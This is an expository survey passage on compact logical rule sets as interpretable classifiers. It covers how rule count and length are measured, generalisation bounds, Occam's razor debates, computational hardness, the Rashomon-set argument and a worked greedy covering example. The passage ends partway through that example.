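# Compact logical rule sets as interpretable models: rule count, rule length and predictive accuracy

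## Logical rules and how the size of a rule set is counted

A logical rule set is a predictive model made of if-then statements, such as "if the patient smokes and is over 50, predict lung disease". Learning algorithms find these statements in data, and their designers usually want the whole model to be short enough to read. They measure its size by counting the rules and the conditions inside them. The main research questions are how much limiting those counts reduces predictive accuracy, and whether a low count means that a person understands the model.

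The setting is supervised classification on tabular data. Each row of a table describes one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant. Each column holds a feature, such as age or income, except for one column that gives the class, such as ill or healthy for a patient and repaid or defaulted for a loan applicant. A learner takes rows with a known class, the training data, and returns a model that predicts the class of new rows. The model's accuracy is the share of rows it classifies correctly. The important measure is accuracy on test data, which consists of rows not used in training.

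### Conditions, rules and binarisation

A condition, or literal, is a test on one feature, such as "age over 50". A rule joins conditions with AND and specifies the class to predict when all of them hold. The rule's length is the number of conditions it contains, and its coverage is the set of rows on which they all hold.

Most learners of this kind accept only yes-or-no columns, so numeric and categorical columns must first be converted, a step called binarisation. *Diverse Rule Sets* (Zhang and Gionis, 2020) gives each category its own yes-or-no column (one-hot encoding) and cuts numeric columns into bins. *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) cuts each feature into two, three or four intervals before encoding it, producing tables of 3 to 384 columns. The choice of cuts limits the conditions a rule can contain. For example, if age is cut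 only at 50, no rule can test whether someone is over 65.

The number of conditions also depends on how the features are binarised. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. The model has five conditions if each interval, such as "aged 18 to 20", is one binary column. It has eight if each column holds a single threshold, because each interval then needs two columns.

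### Rule sets and their two normal forms

A rule set is a collection of rules in no particular order. In the simplest version every rule predicts the same target class, and the model predicts that class when any rule holds. Such a model is an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form (DNF). Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, use an example with six yes-or-no features:

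(f1 AND f2 AND f6) OR (f3 AND f4) OR f5

The model has three rules, of lengths 3, 2 and 1, for a total of six conditions. A row with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 for f1 to f6 is classified as negative because it satisfies none of the rules. The longest rule requires f2, the next requires f4, and the shortest requires f5, and all three are 0. A row with the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 satisfies f1 AND f2 AND f6, which is enough for a positive prediction.

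Conjunctive normal form (CNF) is the mirror image, an AND of ORs, and each OR in it is a clause. To convert the example, pick one condition from each rule, join the picks with OR, and do this for every possible combination. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 combinations:

(f1 OR f3 OR f5) AND (f1 OR f4 OR f5) AND (f2 OR f3 OR f5) AND (f2 OR f4 OR f5) AND (f6 OR f3 OR f5) AND (f6 OR f4 OR f5)

This formula gives the same answer as the DNF on every possible row, and none of its clauses is redundant, but it contains 18 conditions, three in each of six clauses. The count therefore depends on the form as well as the function. Swapping every AND and OR in the original example reverses the sizes, so that the CNF has six conditions and the DNF needs 18. Neither form is smaller in general, and a learner restricted to one of them will need many conditions to express some simple functions.

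DNF makes positive predictions easy to justify because one satisfied rule is enough, while CNF makes negative predictions easy to justify because one failed clause is enough. For example, the negative row above fails (f2 OR f4 OR f5), so a reader doesn't need to check the other five clauses.

### Defaults, conflicts and rule lists

When no rule covers a row, the model makes a default prediction. If all the rules predict one class, the default is the other class. Rule sets can also contain rules for several classes, and then two rules may cover the same row and disagree. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) assigns uncovered rows to the most common class in the training data and resolves conflicts by using the rule that scores best on that data. On the paper's three datasets, the model used the default or the tie-break for 14% to 22% of rows. Such a tie-break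 ranks the rules, so a set with many conflicts has an implicit order.

A rule list makes the order explicit through the form "if, else if, else". The first rule that holds decides the prediction, and a final "else" covers the remaining rows. Rules in a list therefore never conflict, but each rule after the first applies only when all the rules above it fail. Lakkaraju and colleagues show a medical list whose third rule reads "if BMI ≥ 0.2 and age ≥ 60, then diabetes". Written in full, this rule has six conditions instead of two: not (respiratory illness and smoker and age ≥ 50), and not at risk of depression, and BMI ≥ 0.2, and age ≥ 60.

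The hidden negations matter only when an earlier rule predicts a different class. All three rules in Rudin's arrest model predict arrest, so a reader can ignore their order and treat the list as a DNF.

### What "inherently interpretable" claims

People call rule sets and rule lists inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design, because anyone who reads the rule that fired has read the computation that produced the prediction. Rudin writes that such models "provide their own explanations", and that these explanations are faithful to what the model computes.

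The usual alternative is to train a black box, a model too complicated or secret for anyone to follow, and then explain it with a simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin objects that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. A copy that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases explains the other 10% wrongly. Even where the predictions agree, the reasons can differ. A copy may use race to reproduce predictions that the original computed from age and criminal record, because these features are correlated. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for current systems, counting a predictor as interpretable by design only if the prediction itself runs through a structure that people can inspect. This excludes strong tabular predictors built on many layers of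 attention.

Faithfulness follows from the definition, but ease of understanding does not. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, point out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argue that explanations read directly off trees and lists can contain any amount of redundancy. They ask for an irreducible explanation, a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. In the running example, a reader who checks why the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 is negative may go through all six conditions, even though the zeros at f2, f4 and f5 are enough to guarantee that result. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, object that existing definitions give no guidance on how to build an interpretable model. Without a rigorous and practical definition, most designers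 of rule learners have settled for counts as a measure of interpretability.

### The measures

A model has n rules, r₁ to rₙ. For a rule r, len(r) is the number of conditions and cover(r) is the set of rows where r holds. N is the number of rows in the table. The values below are for the running example, on a table that contains each of the 64 possible rows once.

| Measure | Formula | As DNF | As CNF |
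|---|---|---|---|
| Rule count (clause count in CNF) | n | 3 | 6 |
| Mean rule length | (1/n) × Σ len(rᵢ) | 2 | 3 |
| Maximum rule length | max len(rᵢ) | 3 | 3 |
| Total conditions | Σ len(rᵢ) | 6 | 18 |
| Distinct features | number of different features in all rules together | 6 | 6 |
| Coverage rate | size of [cover(r₁) ∪ … ∪ cover(rₙ)] / N | 43/64 | – |
| Mean overlap | 2/(n(n−1)) × Σ size of [cover(rᵢ) ∩ cover(rⱼ)] / N, over all pairs i < j | 0.07 | – |

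Rule count is the oldest and coarsest of these measures. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) rejects it because three rules of 100 conditions each are probably harder to grasp than five rules of 20. It minimises total conditions instead, and adds one per rule for the predicted class, so the running example would have size 9 in their papers and 6 in papers that count only conditions. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) also defines complexity as the sum of rule lengths, and caps both that sum and the length of the longest rule. Without the cap on length, a learner could put all the allowed conditions into a single unreadable rule.

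The number of **distinct features** is six in both forms of the example. This count matters when collecting each feature takes money or time. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, learned rules for dementia screening from about 145,000 subjects, with 69 features taken from 11 neuropsychological tests. A condition on a new feature may require the patient to do another task, whereas a second condition on a feature already in the model requires no further testing.

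A model can look compact because its default makes most of the predictions. Antony and colleagues compared rule learners on twelve datasets. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues averaged eight rules, which covered only 35% of the test rows. RIPPER, a greedy learner from 1995, averaged seven rules and covered 31%. Antony and colleagues' own method, which selects rules for coverage, covered 97% with seven rules. The clearest example is the Adult census data, where nine rules from the older method covered 6% of the rows and the model was still right 81% of the time, almost entirely because of its default.

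Low coverage is partly a result of tuning. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured only 13% of rows uncovered on their own medical data, but they had accepted only settings that left at most 15% uncovered, whereas Antony and colleagues report just a range for the method's weights. Low coverage also means something different for RIPPER, which learns rules for a single class. It predicts the negative class for uncovered rows, so low coverage means only that it predicts few positives. In a model with rules for every class, the rules give no prediction for an uncovered row.

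**Overlap.** If rules for different classes cover the same row, the reader has to know the tie-break as well as the rules. Researchers measure overlap in several ways that give different impressions. For example, the rule f1 AND f2 AND f6 covers 8 of the 64 possible rows, the rule f5 covers 32, and they share 4. Lakkaraju and colleagues divide the shared rows by all rows in the table, which gives 6%. Antony and colleagues divide by the number of rows one rule covers, which gives 50% or 12.5% depending on the rule. Zhang and Gionis use the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the shared rows divided by the rows that either rule covers. Here it is 1 − 4/36, or 0.89, where 1 would mean no overlap. This overlap is harmless because both rules predict the same class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add that overlap measured on a dataset misses conflicts on rows the dataset doesn't contain. They knew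 of no method that guarantees a rule set will have no conflicts and will give an answer for every possible row.

**Conditions to read for one case.** A person who receives a decision rarely wants the whole model, only the part that bears on their own case. Yu and colleagues (in the 2021 paper) define the size of that part, which they call explanation size. For a rule set it is the length of the rule that holds, or the average length if several rules agree. If rules for different classes hold, the averages for each class add up, and if none holds the reader needs the entire set. For a rule list whose j-th rule fires, it is len(r₁) + len(r₂) + … + len(rⱼ), because the reader must see why every earlier rule failed. (Their formulas again add one for each predicted class; the figures for the running example leave it out.)

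By this measure, explaining a positive prediction in the running example takes 1.5 conditions on average over the 64 possible rows, and explaining a negative one takes all six. If the same three rules form a list, the average depends on their order. With f5 first, then f3 AND f4, then f1 AND f2 AND f6, the average over all rows is 3.1 conditions. In the reverse order it is 5.4. The predictions and every other count are the same in both orders.

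### How two models swap places

The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the measure. Yu and colleagues (2021) give a table with eight rows, whose relevant features are A, B and C, and two models that classify all eight correctly. The rule set is:

- if A, then H
- if not A and not C, then not H
- if not B and C, then H
- if not A and B, then not H

The rule list is: if A, then H; else if B, then not H; else if C, then H; else not H.

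The list and the set compute the same function, so accuracy plays no part in the comparison. The list is smaller in total, with three conditions against seven (7 against 11 when the predicted classes count too), but the set takes fewer checks per case. Averaged over the eight rows, a reader of the set needs 1.8 conditions and a reader of the list needs 2.25. The list is shorter because its later rules depend on earlier ones, so a reader must also check the earlier rules each time a later rule fires. For a row where B is false and C is true, the list requires a check of A even though A makes no difference there, while the set has a rule that omits A.

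The same reversal appears in their experiments on 71 public datasets. Among models that fit the training data perfectly, the smallest lists averaged 9.9 conditions and class labels in total and the smallest sets 20.6, but an explanation needed an average of 6.9 with the lists and only 3.3 with the sets. Test accuracy was about 80% for both. When the learners could trade training errors for smaller models, the lists were smaller on both measures, averaging 2.4 against 6.9 in total and 2.1 against 3.4 per explanation. This last result is weaker than it looks, because the averages cover only the problems each program solved, and these were not the same ones. Also, a list with a single one-condition rule and a default has size 3 in their count, so an average of 2.4 implies that some of the lists have no conditions and always predict the same class.

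Published comparisons between rule sets and rule lists often depend on such a choice. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that on their medical data their rule set had 12 rules with an average length of 3.17, while a competing list had 11 rules with an average length of 8.46. The list is therefore slightly smaller by rule count but much larger by rule length. But they define the length of a rule in a list as its own conditions plus those of all the rules above it, so the two lengths measure different things. That definition also doesn't fit all their results. They give another list 32 rules and an average length of 8.60, but under the definition 32 rules with just one condition each would already average 16.5. It is unclear how much of the reported gap comes from the models and how much from the counting. Comparisons with decision trees, which can also be broken down into rules, raise further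 problems of conversion.

### Trading size against accuracy

Designers control the size of a rule set mainly by setting a hard cap, as Chiu does, or by adding a size penalty, a term in the learner's objective that increases with the number of rules or conditions. Pammer and colleagues, for example, minimise the number of training errors plus a constant times the number of conditions.

The eight-row table shows how penalizing conditions affects which list is chosen. A list with no conditions, which always predicts the same class, gets four rows right. The best list with one condition gets six right, the best with two gets seven, and the three-condition list above gets all eight. If each condition counts as half an error, the three-condition list has the lowest total. At one and a half errors per condition, the one-condition list has the lowest total, and at three errors, the list with no conditions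 does. These four lists form a Pareto front, meaning that no other list is smaller than one of them without being less accurate, or more accurate without being larger. The penalty determines which list on the front is chosen, but the front itself depends on how size is measured.

In this toy case, every condition improves accuracy on the training data. On new rows, an extra condition may improve accuracy, leave it unchanged, or reduce it by fitting noise. Researchers disagree about what usually happens. Lakkaraju and colleagues start from the premise that interpretability and accuracy generally conflict, because interpretability favours simplicity while accuracy favours nuance and exceptions. Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between them, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She writes that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical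 grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, and that being able to read the models led to data corrections that improved accuracy by more than that.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Rudin mainly compares a simple classifier with a different kind of model, such as a neural network or a large ensemble, after careful preparation of the data. This comparison doesn't show how accuracy changes within one kind of model when a size limit cuts a rule list from thirty rules to three. Even if the best rule list is nearly as accurate as the best black box, accuracy could still fall steeply at the smallest sizes.

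It is just as unclear how these counts relate to people's understanding of a rule set. Rudin supports sparsity with the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, but adds that sparsity is useful only in some domains. The estimate doesn't specify whether an item is a rule, a condition or a feature, and the measures above differ in which of these they count. Experiments with human readers can test which count, if any, matters for understanding.

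## What theory says about size and accuracy

Capping the size of a rule set can lower or raise its accuracy on new rows. The cap may exclude the most accurate model, but it also leaves the learner fewer ways to fit noise, so training accuracy becomes a better guide to accuracy on new rows. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a model learned from a sample predicts further cases, describes these effects as two kinds of error. The approximation error is the error of the best model the cap allows. The estimation error is how much worse the learner's choice is than that best model. A general theorem gives an upper limit on the estimation error. The approximation error depends on the pattern in the data, and for some patterns one can calculate how large an accurate rule set has to be.

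### A limit on overfitting

Let H be the class of all models that a learner could return, |H| the number of models in it, and N the number of training rows. A model's true error is the probability that it misclassifies a new row. If the training rows and the new rows are independent draws from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2N]

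The proof starts with a single model chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its training error falls below its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). The chance that this happens to at least one model in H is therefore at most |H| × e^(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root, which is the margin to add to the training error.

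Suppose there are 200 possible conditions and the learner returns five rules of three conditions each. It fills 15 slots with one of 200 conditions each, so H contains at most 200^15 models, or about 3.3 × 10^34. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the margin is about 0.064. A rule set that misclassifies 10% of the training rows therefore has a true error of at most 16.4%, with 95% confidence. Fifty such rules fill 150 slots, and the margin rises to about 0.20. (Filling slots counts the same rules in another order as a new model. Counting each set once lowers the margins to 0.059 and 0.167.)

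The slot count depends on rule count and rule length only through their product, the total number of conditions. Ten times as many conditions make the margin about three times as wide, and reducing the fifty-rule margin back to 0.064 would take about 97,000 rows.

These margins are pessimistic because they hold for every possible source of data, including the worst. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, notes that real problems often need far fewer rows than such bounds imply. Separate test rows give a tighter margin for the error of one particular rule set. The rule set is fixed before the test, so |H| is 1, and 10,000 test rows give a margin of 0.012. The bound is more useful for showing what makes overfitting possible.

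### Few models or short models

The formula depends on H only through the number of models it contains. If someone draws 3.3 × 10^34 sets of fifty long rules at random before seeing any data, and the learner chooses among them, the margin is again 0.064, although every model in the class is unreadable. If a learner may return up to fifty rules but returns five, the formula still gives the margin for fifty. Sterkenburg traces this point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

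The smaller margin can hold without a hard cap on size if the learner's designer divides the risk δ among the sizes in advance, for example by giving sets of k rules the share δ/2^k. With three conditions per rule, the margin is then 0.066 for a five-rule model and 0.204 for a fifty-rule model, whichever the learner chooses. Minimising training error plus this size-dependent margin is called structural risk minimisation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, defends it as a reason for giving up some fit for simplicity.

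The size penalties in actual rule learners only loosely resemble this margin. The margin grows with the square root of the number of conditions, while most learners add the same penalty for each condition. Pammer and colleagues scale their penalty so that, relative to the error rate, it shrinks as 1/√N, which matches the theory. But they also lower the penalty as the number of features grows, whereas the margin in the bound widens because more features allow more possible models.

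### Occam's razor and its critics

The best-known theorem of this kind is named after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that an algorithm learns successfully if it can always find, in polynomial time, a nearly smallest model that agrees with all its training rows. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, give a version with a weaker requirement, in which the model's description may grow with the number of rows, N, but no faster than N^β for some β below 1. Such a model compresses the data, because a description much shorter than N bits is enough to reconstruct all N yes-or-no labels from the unlabeled rows. A table that stores every training row also fits perfectly, but it compresses nothing, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

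For a model with no training errors, the margin is (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / N, without the square root. In the running example, that is 0.008 for five rules and 0.08 for fifty. The proof resembles the one above. A model with true error above ε classifies all N training rows correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, and the number of short models is limited. On noisy data, though, there is usually no small model without training errors.

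In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that people use the razor for two different claims. The first is that if two models have the same true error, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is valuable in itself. Domingos accepts this. The second is that if two models have the same *training* error, the simpler one probably has the lower true error. Domingos calls this claim unfounded as a general principle, and the theorem doesn't support it, because a small class of complicated models gets the same guarantee. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, formalized the objection by proving a parallel theorem for complex models, which on the usual reading would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor". *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) adds that Blumer and colleagues probably meant to connect finding small models with learning in polynomial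 time, not to prove the razor.

The size of a model also depends on the features available to its rules. Rudin's arrest model had five or eight conditions, depending on how the features were binarised. In a more extreme case, a rule set needs hundreds of rules to test whether an odd number of features equal 1, but only one condition if the analyst adds a column that records this.

Sterkenburg accepts both of the critics' points and applies simplicity to classes of models instead of single models. The measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of rows for which the class contains a model for every possible labelling. It doesn't depend on how the models are written down. A class of 200^15 models has a VC dimension of at most 114, because 115 rows have more labellings than the class has models. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants training error to be a reliable guide to true error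 has to choose a class with a low VC dimension. This reliability ensures only that the learner comes close to the best model in the class, which may still be a poor one, so knowledge of the subject has to limit how far one simplifies.

For rule learners, the theorem justifies a cap on size as one way to fix a small class in advance. The capped class is small because there are few short descriptions, and so few short rule sets. Short rule sets are easier to read than the members of another equally small class might be, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are more accurate.

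Experiments on Domingos's second claim have had mixed results. Webb (1996), in *Further Experimental Evidence Against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, added branches to finished decision trees without changing any prediction on the training rows. On average, the larger trees were more accurate on new rows. Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, sampled many different trees that all fit the training data, and found that in most domains the smaller trees tended to be more accurate. These results are compatible because smaller trees can be more accurate on average even if a particular way of enlarging them improves accuracy. Webb added branches based on the assumption that similar cases belong to the same class, and a count of branches doesn't include this information about the world.

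In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos (2000) also proposed judging a model by the search that produced it. Under this approach, the same model has a higher expected error if the learner examined more candidates before finding it. Two versions of the method significantly improved the accuracy of a rule learner. Like the bound, the method counts models that could have been chosen, but it includes only those the learner actually examined.

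### Functions with no small rule set

Short descriptions can express only some functions, and three examples show how quickly a rule set can grow.

In the parity problem, the class is positive when an odd number of d binary features equal 1. A rule that leaves out any feature covers rows of both classes, because flipping that feature changes the class. An error-free rule must therefore test all d features, so it covers only one row, and each of the 2^(d−1) positive rows needs its own rule.

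"At least 5 of 10" is a points score with one point per feature and a threshold of five. To cover a row with exactly five ones without errors, a rule has to require all five, since otherwise it would also cover a row with four. That rule can't cover any other row with exactly five ones, so each of the 252 such rows needs its own rule.

An AND of d two-way ORs has the form (a₁ OR b₁) AND (a₂ OR b₂) AND … AND (a_d OR b_d). In DNF it becomes 2^d rules of length d, because each rule must contain one feature from every pair. The formula is already in CNF, with d clauses.

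| Function | Smallest DNF | Smallest CNF |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 features | 512 rules of length 10 (5,120 conditions) | 512 clauses of length 10 (5,120) |
| At least 5 of 10 | 252 rules of length 5 (1,260) | 210 clauses of length 6 (1,260) |
| AND of 10 two-way ORs | 1,024 rules of length 10 (10,240) | 10 clauses of length 2 (20) |

A rule list avoids the problem in the last row. Kearns and Vazirani show that lists whose rules have at most k conditions can express every DNF whose rules have at most k conditions and every CNF whose clauses have at most k. The AND of ten ORs becomes a list of ten rules of the form "if not a₁ and not b₁, then negative", which predicts positive by default.

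These sizes are for models that are right on every possible row, and much smaller models can come close. Suppose all 1,024 rows of the points score are equally common. Always predicting positive is right on 62% of them. The five rules "f1 and f2", "f3 and f4", "f5 and f6", "f7 and f8" and "f9 and f10" have ten conditions in total and are right on 80%. Splitting the features into two groups of five and writing one rule for each set of three features within a group gives 20 rules with 60 conditions, which are right on 87%. Getting the remaining 13% right requires another 1,200 conditions.

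In the same example, longer rules make fewer mistakes, but a set needs more of them to cover the positive rows. The one-condition rule "f1" covers half the rows and is right on 75% of them. "f1 and f2 and f3" covers an eighth and is right on 94%. A rule with five conditions is always right but covers only one row in 32. Under a cap of five rules, error-free rules of length five cover at most 160 rows, so the model is right on at most 53% of all rows, which is worse than always predicting positive. The five two-condition rules make more mistakes individually but are much more accurate as a set. A learner that limits the rule count and also requires near-perfect rules can therefore lose more accuracy than it would from the limit alone.

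A few rules cannot approximate parity over ten features well. If all rows are equally common, any rule that tests fewer than all ten is right exactly half the time, and five rules that test all of them raise accuracy only from 50% to 50.5%.

### The case for more layers

A DNF has two layers, with ANDs of conditions joined by a single OR. Since some functions are small only as DNF and others only as CNF, researchers proposed models that nest ANDs and ORs in several layers. Pammer and colleagues cite networks in negation normal form, which include every DNF and CNF as special cases. In these networks, ANDs and ORs may alternate to any depth, and NOT applies only to single features.

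The gain from layering can be large. For example, a formula that joins the AND of ten two-way ORs by OR to ten two-way ANDs on 20 other features has 40 conditions. The same formula needs 1,034 rules with 10,260 conditions in total as a DNF, or 10,240 clauses of length 12 as a CNF. Parity also shrinks if later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Comparing two values takes four conditions, (a and not b) or (not a and b), and nine such comparisons give the parity of ten features. This takes 36 conditions, compared with 5,120 as a DNF.

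Extra layers add little to the risk of overfitting. A formula with k conditions can nest its ANDs and ORs in fewer than 8^k ways, so for a formula that uses 15 of the 200 conditions, the margin rises from 0.064 to at most 0.075. But a reader of a layered formula has to keep track of intermediate results, and the total number of conditions doesn't reflect this extra work. Layered formulas are also harder to learn in the worst case.

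### Why small accurate rule sets are hard to find

Finding a small, accurate rule set can be computationally hard even when one exists. The simplest version of the task is to find the shortest single rule that covers all positive rows and no negative ones. Each condition that holds on every positive row excludes some of the negative rows, and the learner must find the fewest conditions that together exclude them all. Kearns and Vazirani treat this as the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A greedy method, which always adds the condition that excludes the most remaining negative rows, returns a rule at most about ln N times as long as the shortest, where N is the number of negative rows.

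Approximating the smallest whole DNF is hard even for a learner that knows the correct class of every possible row. Khot and Saket (2008), in *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions*, proved that with d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a DNF within a factor of d^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any fixed ε above zero. The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no quasi-polynomial algorithms, which are only slightly slower than polynomial ones. Greedy covering already achieves a factor proportional to d, so the guarantee can't be improved much.

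Predicting as well as a small DNF can be easier than finding one. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) notes that Leslie Valiant, who introduced the standard theory of efficient learning, showed how to learn any DNF with at most q rules, for fixed q. One method uses the fact that a DNF with three rules can be rewritten as a CNF, an AND of ORs, with up to three conditions in each OR. The learner starts with every possible OR of that size and deletes each one that fails on a positive row. With 200 conditions, it starts with about 1.3 million ORs, and those that remain can predict well even if there are too many for anyone to read. Proper learning, which must return a DNF, is hard in general. Requiring a readable model can therefore make the computation much harder even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

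If the number of rules grows with the number of features, prediction itself appears to be intractable. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) proves that no efficient algorithm learns such DNFs, however slowly the rule count grows, provided that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number K of seed bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) restates how a DNF with at most 2^K rules can compute an output bit from a row that describes which seed bits that output bit uses. A learner that predicted these bits better than chance would distinguish the string from a random one, contradicting the assumption. For formulas with three layers, the 2021 paper shows that even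 slightly beating chance is hard when all rows are equally likely, again under an assumption about such generators.

*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) reports that the best known algorithm for learning DNF takes time that grows roughly as 2^(d^(1/3)). It also cites a proof that learners that use only averages over the data, not individual rows, can't efficiently learn parity or DNF, even when all rows are equally likely. This proof needs no unproven assumption. Many practical rule learners are close to this type, because they score a candidate condition by counting the positive and negative rows it covers. Other learners first collect candidate rules and then select among them. For these, Zhang and Gionis show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient method can draw a nearly uniform sample from all the accurate rules in a table.

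These results all describe the worst case as the number of features grows. They don't show how hard the problem is for a particular medical table with 50 columns, and exact solvers find provably smallest models for some tables. But no fast learner can guarantee the smallest model for every table, so when a learner returns a large rule set, the reason may be its search rather than the data.

### The Rashomon-set argument

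*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) offers a reason to expect that simple, accurate models often exist. It defines the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training error is within some tolerance θ of the best, and the Rashomon ratio as the share of the class that belongs to this set. If many models are nearly as good as the best, a simple one is likely to be among them.

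Their first theorem compares a large class of models with a smaller class inside it. Suppose some model in the smaller class has a true error within γ of the best in the large class. Then, with high probability, the lowest training error in the smaller class is above the lowest true error in the large class by at most γ plus a small sampling term, and below it by at most the finite-class margin for the smaller class. An analyst could then search only the simple models and lose almost no accuracy. But the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, and the authors say nobody can check this because it depends on true errors.

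A second theorem instead assumes a large Rashomon ratio and treats the simple class as a random sample from the large one. If 1% of 100,000 models are nearly optimal, a random sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If 0.1% are nearly optimal, the sample must contain 5,156 models. The authors call this set-up artificial because nobody chooses simple models at random.

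A third theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that the loss changes smoothly between nearby models. The Rashomon set then contains several simple models, and more of them if it is large. The smoothness assumption fits rule sets poorly, because changing one condition can turn a prediction from right to wrong. Parity shows that the argument needs some assumption of this kind. When all rows are equally common, a DNF that predicts parity perfectly has no small DNF close to it that does nearly as well.

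Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public classification datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points, and trained five standard algorithms, from logistic regression to boosted trees. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five algorithms' training accuracies were within about five points of each other, and each algorithm was about as accurate on new rows as on training rows. They therefore suggest comparing very different algorithms as an easy check. If the algorithms perform alike, a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The researchers describe such correlations as "evidence for (though not proof of)" the idea that their assumptions roughly hold in practice.

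Even the large ratios were only around 10^−37 percent. At that ratio, a random sample would need more than 10^39 models for a 99% chance of including a good one, but the class of five three-condition rules has at most 3.3 × 10^34 models. The random-sample theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a rule set of that size. Simple models may still be much better than random ones, but that is an empirical question. The simple models in the experiment were logistic regression and ordinary decision trees, so the results don't show that five rules would have been enough. In the random-sample theorem, as in the finite-class bound, a "simpler" model is just one from a smaller class.

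The study also tested progressively larger model classes, using deeper trees and higher-degree polynomials. On all 52 datasets, including 14 for regression, the training error first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. After a certain point, the error hardly changed and the ratio fell. The class at this turning point was often a good choice for accuracy on new data. If rule sets behave the same way, the first few rules should provide most of the accuracy, and a cap should reduce accuracy much only if it is set below the turning point.

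*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a reason why good simple models might be common in some fields. Noisy outcomes make complex models generalise worse, so analysts who check their models on held-out rows move to simpler classes. The paper argues that simpler classes tend to have larger Rashomon ratios, so still simpler models are more likely to do well too. It proves this for decision trees under two assumptions: every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more rows correctly than incorrectly, and some features are so uninformative that no good tree can rely on them alone. The authors also measured the ratio on 19 datasets, for trees and linear models of different complexity. If this explanation is right, small rule sets should lose the least accuracy where outcomes are hard for any model to predict, and the most where the classes follow an exact but intricate rule,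 such as parity.

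## Experiments with greedy rule learners

Finding the smallest accurate rule set is hard, so most rule learners build a set greedily. They add one condition and one rule at a time, choosing the best-scoring option at each step. Experiments with these learners gave the first evidence on how many rules a model needs.

### Separate-and-conquer on a small table

The usual greedy scheme is called separate-and-conquer, or covering. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023) traces it to Ryszard Michalski's AQ algorithm of 1969. The learner finds a rule for the target class, removes the rows that the rule covers, and looks for another rule in the rest. It stops when no rows of the target class are left or when it finds no acceptable rule.

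The table below has four yes-or-no features, and the target class is positive.

| Row | A | B | C | D | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | positive |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
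| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | negative |

Suppose the learner scores a rule by its precision, the share of positive rows among those it covers, and breaks ties in favour of the rule that covers more positive rows. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each condition. D scores 6/7, C scores 4/5, A and B score 3/4 each, and no negated condition scores above 1/2, so the learner adds D. The rule still covers one negative row, row 10. Adding A, B or C would exclude that row, and the learner chooses C because it keeps four positive rows, while A and B keep three each. The learner stops at C AND D because this rule covers no negative rows.

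The learner now removes rows 2 to 5. Only rows 1 and 6 are still positive, and the same procedure finds A AND D for row 1 and B AND D for row 6. The finished set is

(C AND D) OR (A AND D) OR (B AND D)

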